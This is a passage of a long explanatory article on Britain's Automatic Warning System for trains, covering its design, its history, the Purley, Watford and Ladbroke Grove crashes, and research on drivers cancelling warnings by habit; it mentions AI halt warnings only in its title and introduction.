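# Cancelled and isolated warnings: Britain's Automatic Warning System, the Southall crash, and AI halt warnings

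## Railway signals and how the Automatic Warning System works

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) is safety equipment in the driving cabs of British trains. As a train nears a signal, AWS sounds a bell if the signal is green and a horn if it is not. If the driver does not press a button to acknowledge the horn, AWS applies the brakes. AWS has been the national warning system on Britain's main passenger lines since the 1950s, according to the *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), a guide for drivers and signallers from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. RSSB still lists the guide as live.

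AWS has failed when drivers cancelled a warning and then did not brake, and when trains ran with the equipment off, as an express did before it crashed at Southall, in west London, in 1997. The same problems may affect any warning that a person can dismiss, including notices to users that an AI system is about to halt.

### Why a driver brakes long before the red

A train running at 125 miles an hour covers about 56 metres every second. Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a train has to brake more gently than a car. If, for illustration, the brakes slow the train by 0.75 metres per second every second, it needs about 75 seconds and a little over two kilometres to stop. Drivers can't count on seeing a red light two kilometres away, least of all in fog or round a curve, so the railway has to warn them well before the train reaches it.

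The Department of Transport's (1990) report on an accident at Purley, in south London, lists the four "aspects" (the railway's word for what a signal shows) of the colour-light signals on a main line with AWS. Red means stop, green means clear, and single yellow and double yellow both mean caution. A driver heading towards a red normally passes a double yellow first, then a single yellow at the next signal, before reaching the red. There are two cautions because the signals on a line like this can stand closer together than a fast train's stopping distance, so a train at full speed may have to start slowing at the double yellow.

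So the driver has to respond to a red signal before it comes into view. Railway people call passing a red without authority a SPAD, short for "signal passed at danger". (A signaller can authorise a driver to pass a red, for instance when the signal is faulty.) At high speed, a driver who does nothing at the yellows will have a SPAD, because by the time the red is visible the train can no longer stop before reaching it.

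AWS exists to make the yellows hard to miss.

### One warning, step by step

A train approaching a single yellow signal passes over two magnets in the middle of the track, one just beyond the other. They are normally about 200 yards (183 metres) before the signal, but RSSB notes that they may be further from it on high-speed lines and closer to it on slow lines and at platforms. A receiver under the train detects their magnetic fields.

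The train first crosses a permanent magnet, which needs no power and is enough on its own to set off a warning. It then crosses an electromagnet, which carries current only when the signal is green. If the receiver detects the electromagnet straight after the permanent magnet, the bell rings and the driver doesn't have to do anything. At a yellow signal, the electromagnet is off. According to Network Rail, the company that runs the track, the receiver then detects only one magnet and the horn sounds.

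Drivers are unlikely to confuse the bell or chime with the horn. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, a study for RSSB by McLeod, Walker and Mills, describes the bell or chime as a 1200 hertz tone and the horn as a steady 800 hertz tone.

The driver now has to press the button, which is called cancelling the warning. The time limit is usually given as two seconds, though RSSB gives two to three. If the driver does not cancel in time, AWS applies the emergency brakes. If the driver does cancel, the horn stops, the brakes stay off, and a small round indicator in the cab, which drivers call the sunflower, changes from all black to black and yellow segments. It stays that way as a reminder that the last warning was a horn and that the driver cancelled it.

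A black disc after a bell means that the signal is green, but a black disc while the horn is sounding means that the driver has not yet cancelled the warning and the brakes are about to go on.

Pressing the button is therefore evidence that somebody in the cab reacted to a noise, and it also prevents automatic braking. McLeod and colleagues describe it as an override that leaves the driver in manual control, so safety then depends on the driver's reliability. AWS does not measure the train's speed or check whether the driver brakes after cancelling the warning. It responds in the same way whether the driver has seen the yellow signal, understood it and reached for the brake, or has pressed the button while thinking about something else.

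### The same horn for double yellow, yellow and red

RSSB states that AWS cannot distinguish between red, single yellow and double yellow signals. The same horn sounds for all three because the electromagnet is either on or off, so the equipment can only separate green from everything else.

AWS was originally designed to repeat the message of a distant signal, an older kind of signal with a movable arm, which gives advance notice of the stop signals ahead. A distant signal has only two positions, clear and caution, so AWS needed only two sounds. Colour-light signals introduced more aspects, but AWS kept the same two sounds.

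A driver following a slower train may pass several signals in a row showing yellow or double yellow. At each one, the horn sounds and the driver presses the button. If the train is already going slowly enough, the driver doesn't need to do anything else. If the train in front then stops, the next signal will be red. The horn, the button and the sunflower work exactly as they did at the earlier signals, so the driver has to look at the signal itself to see that it is red.

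Signals are not the only cause of the horn, either. RSSB lists several more:

- a permanent drop in the speed limit, where the limit beforehand is 60 mph or more and the drop is at least a third
- temporary and emergency speed restrictions, for which staff lay portable magnets on the track
- warning boards and indicators on the approach to certain level crossings
- test magnets at the exits of some maintenance depots.

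On a line that trains use in both directions, a magnet meant for trains going one way can set off the horn in trains going the other way. Normally another magnet suppresses the horn. Where there isn't one, a sign about 180 metres past the first magnet shows that the warning did not apply. At any ordinary speed, the driver has to cancel the horn before reaching the sign.

The sunflower shows that the last warning was a horn but, as McLeod and colleagues point out, it does not show what the horn was for. It looks the same after one caution, two cautions in a row, or a caution followed by a speed restriction. The driver has to remember which warnings are still in force and what each referred to, using knowledge of the route and what he or she saw out of the window.

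### What three seconds allow

At 125 mph the horn comes late, because a train covers the 183 metres between the magnets and the signal in about 3.3 seconds. If the horn starts as the train crosses the magnets and the driver takes the full two seconds to cancel it, the train travels 112 metres in that time. That leaves about 70 metres, or a little over a second, to look at the signal, take in its colour and decide what to do. A good driver will usually have seen the signal from further back and had longer to respond.

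The table uses the same arithmetic to show where the automatic brake can and cannot protect a train. It assumes that the driver never presses the button, that the brakes go on after two seconds, and that they slow the train at a steady 0.75 metres per second every second, as before. Real trains vary, and the delay before brakes take full effect would make every figure worse.

| Speed | Time from magnets to signal | Distance run in two seconds | Distance to stop once braking | Where the train stops |
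|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13.6 s | 27 m | 120 m | about 35 m before the signal |
| 60 mph | 6.8 s | 54 m | 480 m | about 350 m past it |
| 100 mph | 4.1 s | 89 m | 1,330 m | about 1,240 m past it |
| 125 mph | 3.3 s | 112 m | 2,080 m | about 2,010 m past it |

At a red signal, the automatic brake can stop a slow train in time but not a fast one. It protects a fast train at the caution signals, where there is still room to stop, but the driver can remove that protection by pressing the button.

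### Equipment that fails towards a warning

The magnets are in this order so that a trackside fault doesn't silence the horn. A single electromagnet that switched on at a caution to sound the horn would be simpler, but if its cable broke or its battery died, the driver would run towards a red signal with no warning.

In the actual arrangement, a loss of power turns off the electromagnet but not the permanent magnet, so every train gets the horn, even at a green signal. Railway engineers call this a right-side failure, meaning a fault that leaves equipment in its safe state. At worst, it causes an unwanted warning or brake application. A wrong-side failure is a fault that removes protection. RSSB's list of fault codes for drivers to report includes both kinds. A horn instead of a bell is code 2, a bell instead of a horn is code 5, and no sound when the horn was due is code 7.

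Engineers are right to prefer the unwanted horn. The drawback is that a driver who hears it at a green signal has to cancel it like any other, and so gets more practice in pressing the button when nothing is wrong.

### The isolating lever

When fail-safe equipment on a train develops a fault that keeps the brakes on, the train blocks the line until somebody can override the equipment. A train can also get stuck without a fault. According to RSSB, a driver whose train stops directly over an AWS magnet cannot cancel the warning, and AWS may have to be switched off if other options, such as driving from the other end, don't work.

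Railway staff call this isolation. On trains of the Southall period they did it with a lever, and the current handbook refers to an isolation switch. Both are out of reach of the driving seat, so a driver cannot casually isolate AWS while driving. The lever also had a seal that anyone moving it had to break, which left evidence for the next person to inspect the cab. These measures keep isolation possible, as it needs to be, but make it deliberate and visible.

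A train with AWS isolated drives as well as it did before, but it has no AWS bell or horn and no automatic brake at a caution. According to RSSB, some cabs have a yellow light that stays on steadily while AWS is isolated. Silence does not always indicate trouble, because some places have no track magnets, including certain complicated stations with a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Isolating AWS deliberately creates a wrong-side condition, often in response to a right-side failure. The original fault was inconvenient but safe. Isolation removes the inconvenience but leaves the train with no protection if the driver misses a yellow signal.

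### The foot pedal and the vigilance device

Two other pieces of cab equipment can brake a train if the driver fails to act, and they are easily confused with AWS. The first is a foot pedal that the driver must keep pressed down while driving. If the driver collapses and the foot comes off the pedal, the brakes go on. A collapsed driver's weight could still hold the pedal down, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which sounds at intervals and brakes the train unless the driver releases the pedal and presses it again.

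The pedal and the vigilance device test whether the driver is conscious and able to move, and neither is connected to the signals. The vigilance device sounds on an empty line under a run of greens just as it does on the way to a red, and a driver can respond to it correctly every time while missing every yellow on the route. Both devices keep working as usual when AWS is isolated, so the cab can seem well protected.

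A train with AWS on board can therefore still reach a red signal at full speed in two ways. The driver may cancel the horn within two seconds at every yellow signal and never brake. Or the lever may be in the isolated position, so that no horn sounds at the yellows and the driver has to rely on sight alone.

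## How the warning spread and drivers came to cancel it, 1906 to 1997

AWS descends from a device that the Great Western Railway introduced in 1906 on its short branch line to Henley-on-Thames. The company, which ran trains from London Paddington to Wales and the west of England, called the device Automatic Train Control. The name was an exaggeration, because the device mainly gave the driver a sound in the cab that matched the distant signal outside.

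The Great Western's system used a long metal ramp between the rails, which lifted a sprung shoe under the locomotive as it passed. When the distant signal was clear, the ramp carried a current that passed through the shoe and rang a bell. When the signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current, and lifting the shoe broke a circuit on the locomotive and started a siren. Later versions also applied the brakes unless the driver lifted a handle. A power cut left the ramp without current, so the siren sounded, just as the horn sounds after a power cut at an AWS magnet. The Great Western had equipped its main lines by the Second World War.

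Lifting the handle showed only that someone in the cab had noticed the siren. The design relied on the driver then braking, which was reasonable for the obvious dangers. A driver who had missed a signal in fog would learn of it from the siren and had no reason to silence it and carry on at speed. A driver who had collapsed would not lift the handle, so the train would stop.

In November 1940 a Great Western driver seems to have cancelled a valid warning. His night express ran off the end of a relief line at Norton Fitzwarren, in Somerset, and 27 people died. He thought he was on the main line alongside and took that line's clear signals for his own. The locomotive had Automatic Train Control, so the siren should have sounded at his own distant signal, and since the brakes did not stop the train he must have silenced it. He had some reason to think the siren was wrong, because he believed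 he was looking at his own green light, so his mistake was different from cancelling a warning without taking it in.

### Magnets, Harrow and Lewisham

In the 1930s the engineer Alfred Hudd developed a system that worked without physical contact, using magnets between the rails instead of a ramp and a receiver on the train instead of a shoe. The London, Midland and Scottish Railway chose it for the line from London to Tilbury and Southend, where it was working by the late 1940s. After nationalisation in 1948, British Railways kept Hudd's magnets, added a bell for clear signals as on the Great Western, and prepared a trial on the main line north from King's Cross.

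The trial was about to start when, on 8 October 1952, a night express from Perth with no warning equipment in its cab passed a caution signal and two stop signals at Harrow and Wealdstone, north-west of London. It ran into the back of a local train standing in the station, and an express coming the other way hit the wreckage. The crash killed 112 people, including the driver and fireman of the Perth train, so nobody could ask them why they had not stopped.

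Ninety people died at Lewisham, in south-east London, on 4 December 1957. In thick fog, a driver missed two caution signals and saw the red one too late to stop. His train hit a stationary one, and a railway bridge collapsed onto the wreckage. This line also had no cab warning, although it had modern colour-light signals. The crash therefore weakened the case for using better signals instead of AWS.

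Both crashes helped move the programme forward, and AWS might well have prevented both. They also fitted the programme's central assumption, because the crews had no horn to respond to. For the same reason, they could not show how drivers would respond to a horn after cancelling it several thousand times.

British Rail's Director of Operations told the Purley inquiry in 1989 that AWS was an aid, and that the duty to observe signals and act on them had always rested with the driver. By then, according to the Department of Transport, almost 80% of the lines that met the criteria for AWS had it.

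### From one siren to three horns

On a line with semaphore signals, a warning at a distant signal usually meant that a stop signal ahead might be at danger and the driver should start braking. The driver of an express with a clear road heard one bell after another, so a siren stood out.

Colour lights changed that by giving drivers more warnings for each stop. Under the old arrangement, a driver stopping at one red signal got one siren, at the distant signal. With three-aspect colour lights (green, yellow and red), the horn sounds at the yellow and again at the red. With four aspects, it sounds at the double yellow, the single yellow and the red, so the driver presses the button three times for one stop. Only one of those presses comes near the moment he has to start braking.

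Even the first warning may sound before the driver needs to brake. The Southern Region's chief traction inspector, who was responsible for driving standards, told the inquiry how drivers normally approached Purley. A driver who met a double yellow would cancel the AWS without braking, then begin to slow down about 200 yards past the signal, with the next one in view at single yellow. At 80 mph the horn sounds roughly five seconds before the signal, and the next 200 yards take about another five, so a good driver would wait some ten seconds between cancelling the warning and braking.

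Cancelling the warning and braking had become separate acts, and between them the driver had to remember that he still needed to brake. Nothing in the cab showed whether he was waiting for the right moment or had forgotten.

Drivers heard the horn more often in heavy traffic. At Purley the first two of the three signals stood a little over 1,000 metres apart. With signals at that spacing, a train held to 40 mph by a slower one ahead would get a horn about once a minute for as long as the two trains stayed close.

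The railway then began using the same horn to warn drivers of speed restrictions. In 1969 an overnight express took a sharp curve at Morpeth, in Northumberland, much too fast and derailed, killing six people. British Rail responded by placing warning boards and AWS magnets ahead of the most severe permanent speed restrictions. It did the same for temporary restrictions after a derailment at Nuneaton in 1975 also killed six people. Each addition made sense, because a driver who forgets a curve needs a warning as much as one who forgets a signal, but each also made the horn less informative.

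The Southern Region foresaw that its dense suburban traffic and closely spaced colour lights would have drivers cancelling the warning very often, which was partly why it was slow to adopt standard AWS. Around 1970 it tried a version that repeated the signals in the cab, with separate indications for the different aspects. This would have met the objection, since a driver who had cancelled the horn could still have seen whether the last signal was a single or a double yellow. The version did not get beyond trials, and the Southern ended up with the ordinary horn.

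### Purley, 4 March 1989

On a Saturday afternoon, a train from Horsham left Purley station and crossed from the slow line to the fast line towards London. A train from Littlehampton, coming up the fast line behind it, passed signal T182 at double yellow, T178 at single yellow, and T168, at the end of the platform, at red. It hit the rear of the Horsham train at a closing speed of 30 to 40 mph, and the first six coaches of the Littlehampton train left the track and went down an embankment. Five passengers died and 88 people needed hospital treatment.

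The driver, R. G. Morgan, had driven trains for 22 years and had never passed a red signal without authority. He had just come back from holiday and reported no illness and no worries at home. He remembered a green signal in a covered stretch of line before Purley, but not the next two signals. Then, at 60 to 70 mph, he saw T168 at red and fully applied the emergency brake. He told the inquiry that "it ran through my mind it should not be that colour".

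By that point he could no longer stop in time. A driver could see T168 from about 293 metres away. A British Rail engineer calculated that a train like this one, at 80 mph on that downhill gradient, needed 990 metres to stop.

No recorder showed what Morgan had done at the two cautions, so the inspector, Alan Cooksey, had to work it out from other evidence. Another driver had passed through half an hour earlier and seen double yellow, single yellow and red in the correct order. Engineers tested the signals for 26 hours after the crash and found no fault. The AWS equipment from the cab also worked on the test bench, though the bell and the emergency brake were slightly slow. With AWS working, a horn must have sounded at each caution, and the brakes would have come on if Morgan had not cancelled both warnings. The guard, who was back in his van by the Coulsdon area, a few miles out, felt no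 braking until the emergency application. Cooksey concluded that Morgan "must have twice reset" the AWS.

That inference about what Morgan did looks sound, but what he was thinking is much harder to establish, and Cooksey was more tentative about it. He thought it unlikely that Morgan had gambled on T168 turning green, because trains often had to stop there and Morgan knew the route. The remaining explanation was a lapse of concentration, which Cooksey treated as something known to happen to experienced and responsible drivers. He also suspected that the signal layout contributed. T178 is visible from more than 1,100 yards away, and he thought such a long view might lead a driver to relax and then be surprised by the short view of T168.

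Other drivers had already passed T168 at red, and two of them described the cancelling from the inside.

In 1984 the driver of a Gatwick Express passed a series of double yellow signals, cancelling the AWS horn at each. He cancelled it again at signal T178 without noticing that this one was a single yellow, and stopped about a coach length past the red signal. He accepted the blame, but told the inquiry that resetting the AWS became "almost automatic" under a run of double yellows. He also objected that the equipment gave the same warning for a single yellow as for a double.

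The second driver, in April 1986, had been following single yellows that each changed to double yellow as he approached, but T178 did not change. He cancelled the horn, let the train run, and then suddenly realised what he had done. He stopped two or three coach lengths past the signal.

These accounts are similar, but the drivers made slightly different mistakes. The first missed a change in the pattern. The second had learned from the last few signals that a yellow would improve, and acted as if this one would too. A horn with a distinct sound for single yellow might have prevented the first mistake, but it would probably have done less for the second driver, who seems to have seen the yellow clearly.

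Cooksey listed three weaknesses in AWS. It did not distinguish single yellow signals from double yellow ones, it gave no lasting display of the signal aspect that the warning referred to, and a driver whose concentration had lapsed could reset it without heeding the warning. He did not think the existing equipment was worth improving. He recommended Automatic Train Protection (ATP), equipment that continuously calculates a safe speed and brakes a train that exceeds it, for all high-speed and intensively used lines. He conceded that normal investment criteria could not justify the cost. British Rail had adopted ATP as policy in November 1988, four months before the crash.

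In September 1990 Morgan pleaded guilty to manslaughter and endangering life, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, 12 of them suspended. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2007.

### Watford, 8 August 1996

Seven years later, a driver passed the same sequence of signals on the other side of London, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Railway Accident at Watford* (1998). The 17:04 from Euston to Milton Keynes was approaching Watford Junction when a signaller decided to send an empty train across its path. At 17:20 he put signal WJ759, which protected the junction, back to red. The signal before it, WJ755, changed to single yellow, and the one before that, WJ751, to double yellow. The passenger train was still more than three miles from the red, so the signals had all changed before its driver could see them.

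The driver passed the double yellow at about 74 mph. He slowed to 60 mph for a speed restriction at Bushey station, between the two caution signals, then accelerated and passed the single yellow at about 65 mph under full power. He was travelling at 68 mph when he saw the red signal and braked as hard as he could. His train passed the signal at about 45 mph and stopped 203 metres beyond it, in the path of the empty train, which hit it at about 50 mph. One passenger died and 69 people were injured.

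The train had a data recorder in each driving cab. The front one logged the horns and the driver's responses, so it would have shown whether he cancelled them, but it had stopped at 07:08 that morning because of an intermittent fault in the device that fed it. The speeds and brake applications above come from the rear recorder, which was working but had no data on AWS in the front cab.

The sunflower in the front cab was showing black and yellow, as it would after a cancelled horn. But the impact could have moved it, so the Health and Safety Executive did not treat it as conclusive. The isolation switch was in its normal position and the equipment passed its tests. As at Purley, the best evidence that the driver cancelled the warnings is that the train did not brake on its own. (The official reports do not agree on how long a driver had before it would. The Purley report gives three seconds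 and the Watford report five to seven, but a train accelerating past a single yellow had overrun either limit.)

The driver said in a written statement that he did not recall either caution or either horn. He later said he felt that both signals had been green, and that his actions bore this out. If he did believe this, he must have pressed the button to cancel a horn at least once while thinking the signal was green, which would have rung a bell instead. His account is an unusually clear description of automatic cancelling, but he reconstructed it after three days in hospital and came to face a manslaughter charge.

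The inspectors found that the driver had "disregarded" the two cautions, but said that the reasons were "not clearly established". "Disregard" was a category in the railway's accident statistics that covered drivers who expected a signal to clear, were not paying attention, did not know the layout or had stopped trusting the signals. The inspectors leaned towards the view that he had expected the signal to clear. He knew that he was following a late train that had to stop at Watford Junction, and signal WJ759 had probably cleared as he approached it on many earlier trips. Regular passengers told the police that they weren't surprised when the train slowed short of the station, because it often did.

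The driver had five SPADs on his record in 29 years of driving, three of them station overruns on slippery rails. At the start of 1995 his employer, North London Railways, rated him "probably incident prone". A year later it moved him to the safest category, partly because he had no incidents in the year under review and partly at a manager's discretion.

A SPAD does not have to end in a collision, and the inspectors thought the track was much of the reason the one at Watford did. The safety margin beyond WJ759 was 148 metres instead of the usual 183. The 60 mph restriction at Bushey was meant to compensate for this, but it ended too soon to do so, and nobody had told the drivers what it was for. The inspectors believed that if the restriction had applied on the approach to WJ759, this driver, who had kept to the limit at Bushey, would in all probability have avoided the collision even after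 cancelling two warnings.

The Crown Prosecution Service charged him with manslaughter in January 1997. The trial ended on 11 March 1998 with a verdict of not guilty.

The inspectors had no doubt that ATP would have prevented the crash. But by then British Rail had tried ATP in two pilot schemes and reported, in March 1994, that it cost too much for general use. The Health and Safety Commission accepted this, so drivers on most lines kept working with the horn, whose weaknesses an official inquiry had set out in 1989.

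### How much the 99% figure can show

Purley and Watford were chosen as examples because people died there. Across the whole network, about 99% of SPADs happened with AWS working, according to paragraphs 12.9 and 12.10 of the *Southall Rail Accident Inquiry Report* (2000) by Professor John Uff, who chaired the public inquiry into the Southall crash. The report also says that drivers became conditioned to cancelling warnings, and that some drivers on suburban services spent most of a shift doing so.

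The figure shows that drivers usually cancelled the warnings that came before a SPAD. If they had not cancelled the horn at the caution signals, the brakes would normally have stopped the train before the red. So AWS, as built, did not reliably keep trains from passing red signals, and better maintenance would have made little difference to the number of SPADs.

The 99% figure alone does not show whether AWS was useful. That also depends on the share of all approaches to red signals that trains made with AWS working. If that share was also 99%, overruns were just as likely with AWS as without it, and the equipment achieved nothing. If it was 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% of approaches produced 1% of the overruns, and a driver without AWS was about ten times as likely to pass a red. The statistics do not include the SPADs that AWS prevented because a driver heard the horn and looked up.

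The 99% figure does not show how many drivers cancelled the warning by reflex, because British Rail recorded a SPAD whenever a train passed a red signal without authority, even by a few metres and even in a siding. A driver who hears the horn, sees the yellow, understands it and brakes slightly too late has a SPAD with AWS working. The annual totals have the same limitation. They rose from fewer than 500 in 1979 to a peak of 953 in the year to March 1992, then fell to 771 in 1995/96. The railway attributed 676 of those 771 to driver error, which covers misjudged braking as well as inattention.

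The two accident reports allow a rough check, because each lists four earlier overruns at the signal where its accident happened.

| Signal and date | Overrun | Explanation on record |
|---|---|---|
| T168, October 1984 | about one coach | cancelled by habit and took a single yellow for a double |
| T168, April 1986 | two or three coaches | expected the single yellow to change |
| T168, November 1986 | about one coach | faulty brakes; managers withdrew the charge |
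| T168, January 1987 | distance past signal not given | driver insisted that T178 had shown double yellow; tests found no fault |
| WJ759, February 1994 | 44 m | lapse of concentration; expected a clear signal |
| WJ759, June 1994 | 18 m | misjudged the locomotive's brakes |
| WJ759, August 1995 | 37 m | misjudgement; driver also blamed the brakes |
| WJ759, July 1996 | 49 m | poor approach to red signals; inspector recommended retraining |

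Only the first is plainly a case of automatic cancellation, and that is on the driver's own account. The second and fifth might be too, combined with an expectation that the signal would clear. The Health and Safety Executive called the circumstances of the fifth "remarkably similar" to those of the 1996 collision. Three others (November 1986, June 1994 and August 1995) concern brakes or misjudged braking, and the one in July 1996 concerns how the driver approached red signals. The driver in January 1987 may have misread the signal, or may have misremembered it afterwards. Eight overruns at two awkward signals are not a representative sample, and the explanations come from drivers who were facing a disciplinary hearing or had already had one. Still, a mixture like this would be consistent with the 99%.

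The inquiry's remark about suburban drivers is better evidence for the habit, since it does not depend on anyone having passed a red signal. It also shows how seldom the habit did harm. A driver who cancels a horn once a minute for six hours makes 360 presses in a shift. At that rate, even a small part of the workforce would make many millions of presses a year, against fewer than a thousand SPADs. Drivers could cancel without thinking and still drive safely because they took their information from the signals. The habit became dangerous when a driver had also missed the signal, which was the situation the horn was meant for.

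## Ladbroke Grove and the studies of automatic cancellation, 1999 to 2005

In the Southall crash of 1997, an express with its AWS isolated had passed a red signal. Two years later another train passed one on the same main line, this time with AWS working. On the morning of 5 October 1999, a three-coach Thames Trains diesel left Paddington for Bedwyn, in Wiltshire. About two miles out, at Ladbroke Grove, it passed signal SN109 at red and entered the path of a Great Western express. The trains met almost head-on at a combined speed of about 130 mph, Railway Gazette reported, and both drivers and 29 passengers died. The passing of SN109 was one of 568 SPADs in Britain in the year to March 2000.

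Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, chaired the public inquiry and published the first part of his report in June 2001. The driver of the Thames train, Michael Hodder, was among the dead, so the inquiry had to work out what he had done from the train's data recorder and had almost no evidence of what he had been thinking.

### What the driver did after each horn

SN87, the signal before SN109, was showing a single yellow. The horn sounded, Hodder cancelled it, and after passing SN87 he took power. The horn sounded again on the approach to SN109, which was red, and he cancelled it again. He passed SN109 at about 40 mph with the train still accelerating, and braked only in the last moments before the collision.

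Even at the red signal, SN109, Hodder was going slowly enough that AWS would probably have prevented the collision if he had not pressed the button. On the same rough braking figures as before, a train doing 40 mph whose driver does not cancel the warning stops about 65 metres past the signal, and the trains collided several hundred metres past it.

Before the inquiry opened, the Independent's *AWS 'at fault' in Paddington crash* reported that experts working for the victims' relatives believed a misaligned track might have caused AWS to ring the bell in Hodder's cab at SN109 instead of sounding the horn. This would have been a serious wrong-side failure, because the bell would have indicated that a red signal was green, and Hodder would have had no warning to cancel. Cullen ruled out this explanation because the evidence was that Hodder had received a warning and cancelled it.

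Cullen did not claim to know why, but he thought the most likely explanation was that Hodder believed he had a signal to proceed at SN109. The signal was hard to read. It shared a gantry with the signals for the neighbouring tracks, and overhead electrical equipment hid its red light from approaching drivers for longer than it hid the red lights of the other signals. Its red lamp was to one side of its other lamps instead of in line below them. The low, bright sun behind the train shone straight onto the lenses. Trains had passed SN109 at red eight times since August 1993.

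Hodder was also a new driver. Thames Trains had recruited him that February, and he had been driving on his own for about two weeks. His training had not covered SN109's record. *Railway Gazette* noted Cullen's criticism of that training, but considered the root cause to be the layout of track and signals that British Rail adopted when it remodelled the approaches to Paddington between 1989 and 1992.

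The Southall express had its AWS isolated, so its driver passed his caution signals without hearing a warning. Hodder's horn worked, but it did not help him, partly because AWS uses the same horn for yellow and red. If he took SN109 for a yellow or a double yellow, he would have expected a horn, and hearing one would have confirmed his mistake. The horn would have contradicted him only if he had taken the signal for green.

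### Asking 277 drivers

The industry called SN109 a multi-SPAD signal because trains had passed it at red several times. One idea for such signals was to put extra AWS magnets on the approach to forewarn drivers. McLeod and colleagues did their study partly because RSSB wanted to know whether the extra magnets would help or would only make the horn sound more often. Their detailed reports date from the summer of 2003.

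In the study, "extended AWS" meant any use of AWS other than announcing the state of a signal. This already included warnings for speed restrictions and level crossings, and would have included warnings for multi-SPAD signals. RSSB did not require it to cover technical changes such as extra tones or indicators, so the study does not assess giving different signals different sounds, the obvious remedy for the weakness that the Purley inquiry had identified.

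The researchers ran focus groups, rode in cabs, searched the industry's incident database and its confidential reporting scheme, obtained a little recorder data, and surveyed 277 drivers by questionnaire. They were trying to explain why drivers ignored the warning, which the designers of the 1930s equipment had not foreseen. They quote the railway writer Adrian Vaughan: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning".

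Of the 277 drivers surveyed, 155 (56%) said they had at some time cancelled an AWS warning "automatically". Of those 155, 77% said they had done it between one and six times, 10% said they did it monthly and 8% weekly. The share who said daily is 2% in the text and 3% in the chart, or three to five drivers. In total, about 30 drivers, roughly one in nine of those surveyed, thought they did it regularly, meaning monthly, weekly or daily.

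These numbers are hard to interpret, and they probably understate the habit. A driver who cancels a horn without taking it in is unlikely to remember doing so. Drivers could presumably count only the occasions that something later brought to their notice, such as a red signal where they did not expect one. "Between one and six times" may therefore be closer to a count of the cancellations that alarmed drivers than of all their automatic cancellations. The 44% who answered no may include drivers with excellent concentration and drivers who never caught themselves. Some may also have been reluctant to admit the habit, although 155 people did. Drivers may also have understood "automatically" differently, since some might use it for any quick, practised press and others only for a press they could not recall a second later.

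The survey shows that automatic cancellation is a common experience among ordinary drivers, not just the few who end up in front of an inquiry. We can't tell from it what share of horns drivers cancel this way.

Drivers' reasons for automatic cancellation included personal factors, the number of warnings, and long runs under caution signals. Extended AWS accounted for about 20% of the reasons. One driver said the horn for a temporary speed restriction seemed less important than the restrictive signals he was approaching.

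The answers about confusion fit this. More than three-quarters of the drivers had met an AWS magnet they weren't expecting, and 18% of those magnets were there for temporary speed restrictions. Sixteen per cent had been confused about what a warning meant, and at 34% of the places where this happened, the warning came from an extended use of AWS. When McLeod and colleagues asked what was likely to make AWS riskier, drivers ranked emergency speed restrictions first, temporary ones second and permanent ones third.

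Yet the same drivers liked AWS. They said that defensive driving largely made up for its limits, and that the network would be less safe if AWS covered only signals. A horn before a sharp curve can prevent a derailment and still make the next signal's horn a little easier to misread. McLeod and colleagues studied the second effect and concluded that extended AWS should be assumed to have made drivers less reliable. They did not try to quantify the risk, so their work cannot show whether the extra SPADs outweigh the derailments avoided.

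### Eleven horns on a recorder

The recorder data are more objective than the questionnaire, but they cover only eleven horn warnings. McLeod and colleagues call them a snapshot of a specific day, driver, driving style and route.

The driver was already operating the button before seven of the eleven horns began. For the other four, he pressed it after the sound began, with an average delay of 0.60 seconds (range 0.49 to 0.89). McLeod and colleagues infer that the response is highly learnt, anticipatory, or both, and suggest that he pressed early when he saw the magnets on the track ahead.

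At seven of the eleven places, the driver pressed the button to cancel the warning before the horn sounded. These early presses are hard to reconcile with the idea of a dazed driver cancelling by reflex, because there was no horn yet to react to. To press early, he had to know that the magnets were coming, so he must have been watching the line or remembering it well. But the early presses do show that he learned nothing from the horn.

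It is unclear whether the driver had also read the signal. If he pressed early only at yellow signals, he must have been attending to the signals and known their colour. If he pressed at every magnet, whatever the signal showed, pressing had become part of passing a magnet. Counting his presses at green signals would distinguish these two cases. The chart records him pressing the button once after a bell, which requires no response, but the study doesn't give the number of bells he heard, so the rate of such presses is unknown.

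The driver's 0.60-second response was quick but not exceptionally so. People in laboratory tests press a button about a fifth of a second after a sound they are waiting for, and he may have had to move his hand. Still, 0.60 seconds left little time to hear the horn, look for the signal, identify it and decide to press. If he did identify the signal, he probably did so before the horn sounded.

On three occasions the driver began to brake after cancelling the warning. On five he accelerated, either as he cancelled or just after. McLeod and colleagues consider this entirely appropriate in most cases, since a driver may get a horn for a speed restriction when his train is already below the new limit, or he may see the next signal clearing. It is therefore hard to identify a dangerous cancellation from a recorder. Hodder also cancelled and accelerated, and until he reached SN109 his record would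 have looked much like a normal one.

McLeod and colleagues had expected to find cases where the driver saw the signal and started braking before the horn sounded, which should be common among good drivers. They found none and could not say why. The absence may be due to chance, since there were only eleven horns, or this driver on this route may have been unusual. Either possibility is a reason not to generalise from the seven early presses. A larger analysis was beyond the project's scope and resources.

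### Mode errors

McLeod and colleagues explain the failures as mode errors, in which the driver responds correctly to the warning but is wrong about what it refers to. The term comes from the study of machines in which the same control or signal has different meanings at different times. For example, typing a password with Caps Lock on by mistake is a mode error, because the same keystrokes would be correct with it off.

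A driver has to keep track of the state of the line in the same way. When the horn sounds, he presses the button, which is the correct response whatever the horn was for. The error is in what he then believes about the line ahead.

The study gives four reasons why wider use of AWS makes such errors more likely. Three follow from the way the equipment works: one horn stands for many different things, several warnings can be in force at once, and the sunflower does not show what the last warning was for. The fourth is that drivers now have to respond to the horn in many more ways, such as stopping, slowing to 40, looking out for a level crossing, or carrying on as they are.

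This variety seems to do the most damage, because it affects what drivers learn. If a warning always calls for the same action, drivers can respond automatically without much harm, since they will take that action automatically too. If the action varies and only the button press stays the same, drivers practise pressing the button.

In incident data for 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of a SPAD was a driver's failure to respond to a caution signal. McLeod and colleagues treat these failures as mode errors, in which the driver cancels the warning correctly but misinterprets the circumstances. The data don't establish this, because they record only that the driver cancelled the warning and did not brake. A driver who thought the horn was for a speed restriction would have made a mode error, but one who cancelled it automatically, without forming any belief about it, would be recorded the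 same way.

### One scenario, step by step

McLeod and colleagues wrote twenty scenarios, based mostly on conversations with drivers, to see how a competent driver could make a mistake. They laid each scenario out along a timeline and marked where any of eighteen "situational factors", such as time pressure, distraction, or expectations about the route, might affect the driver. They assumed that a mode error becomes more likely with each factor present during a warning.

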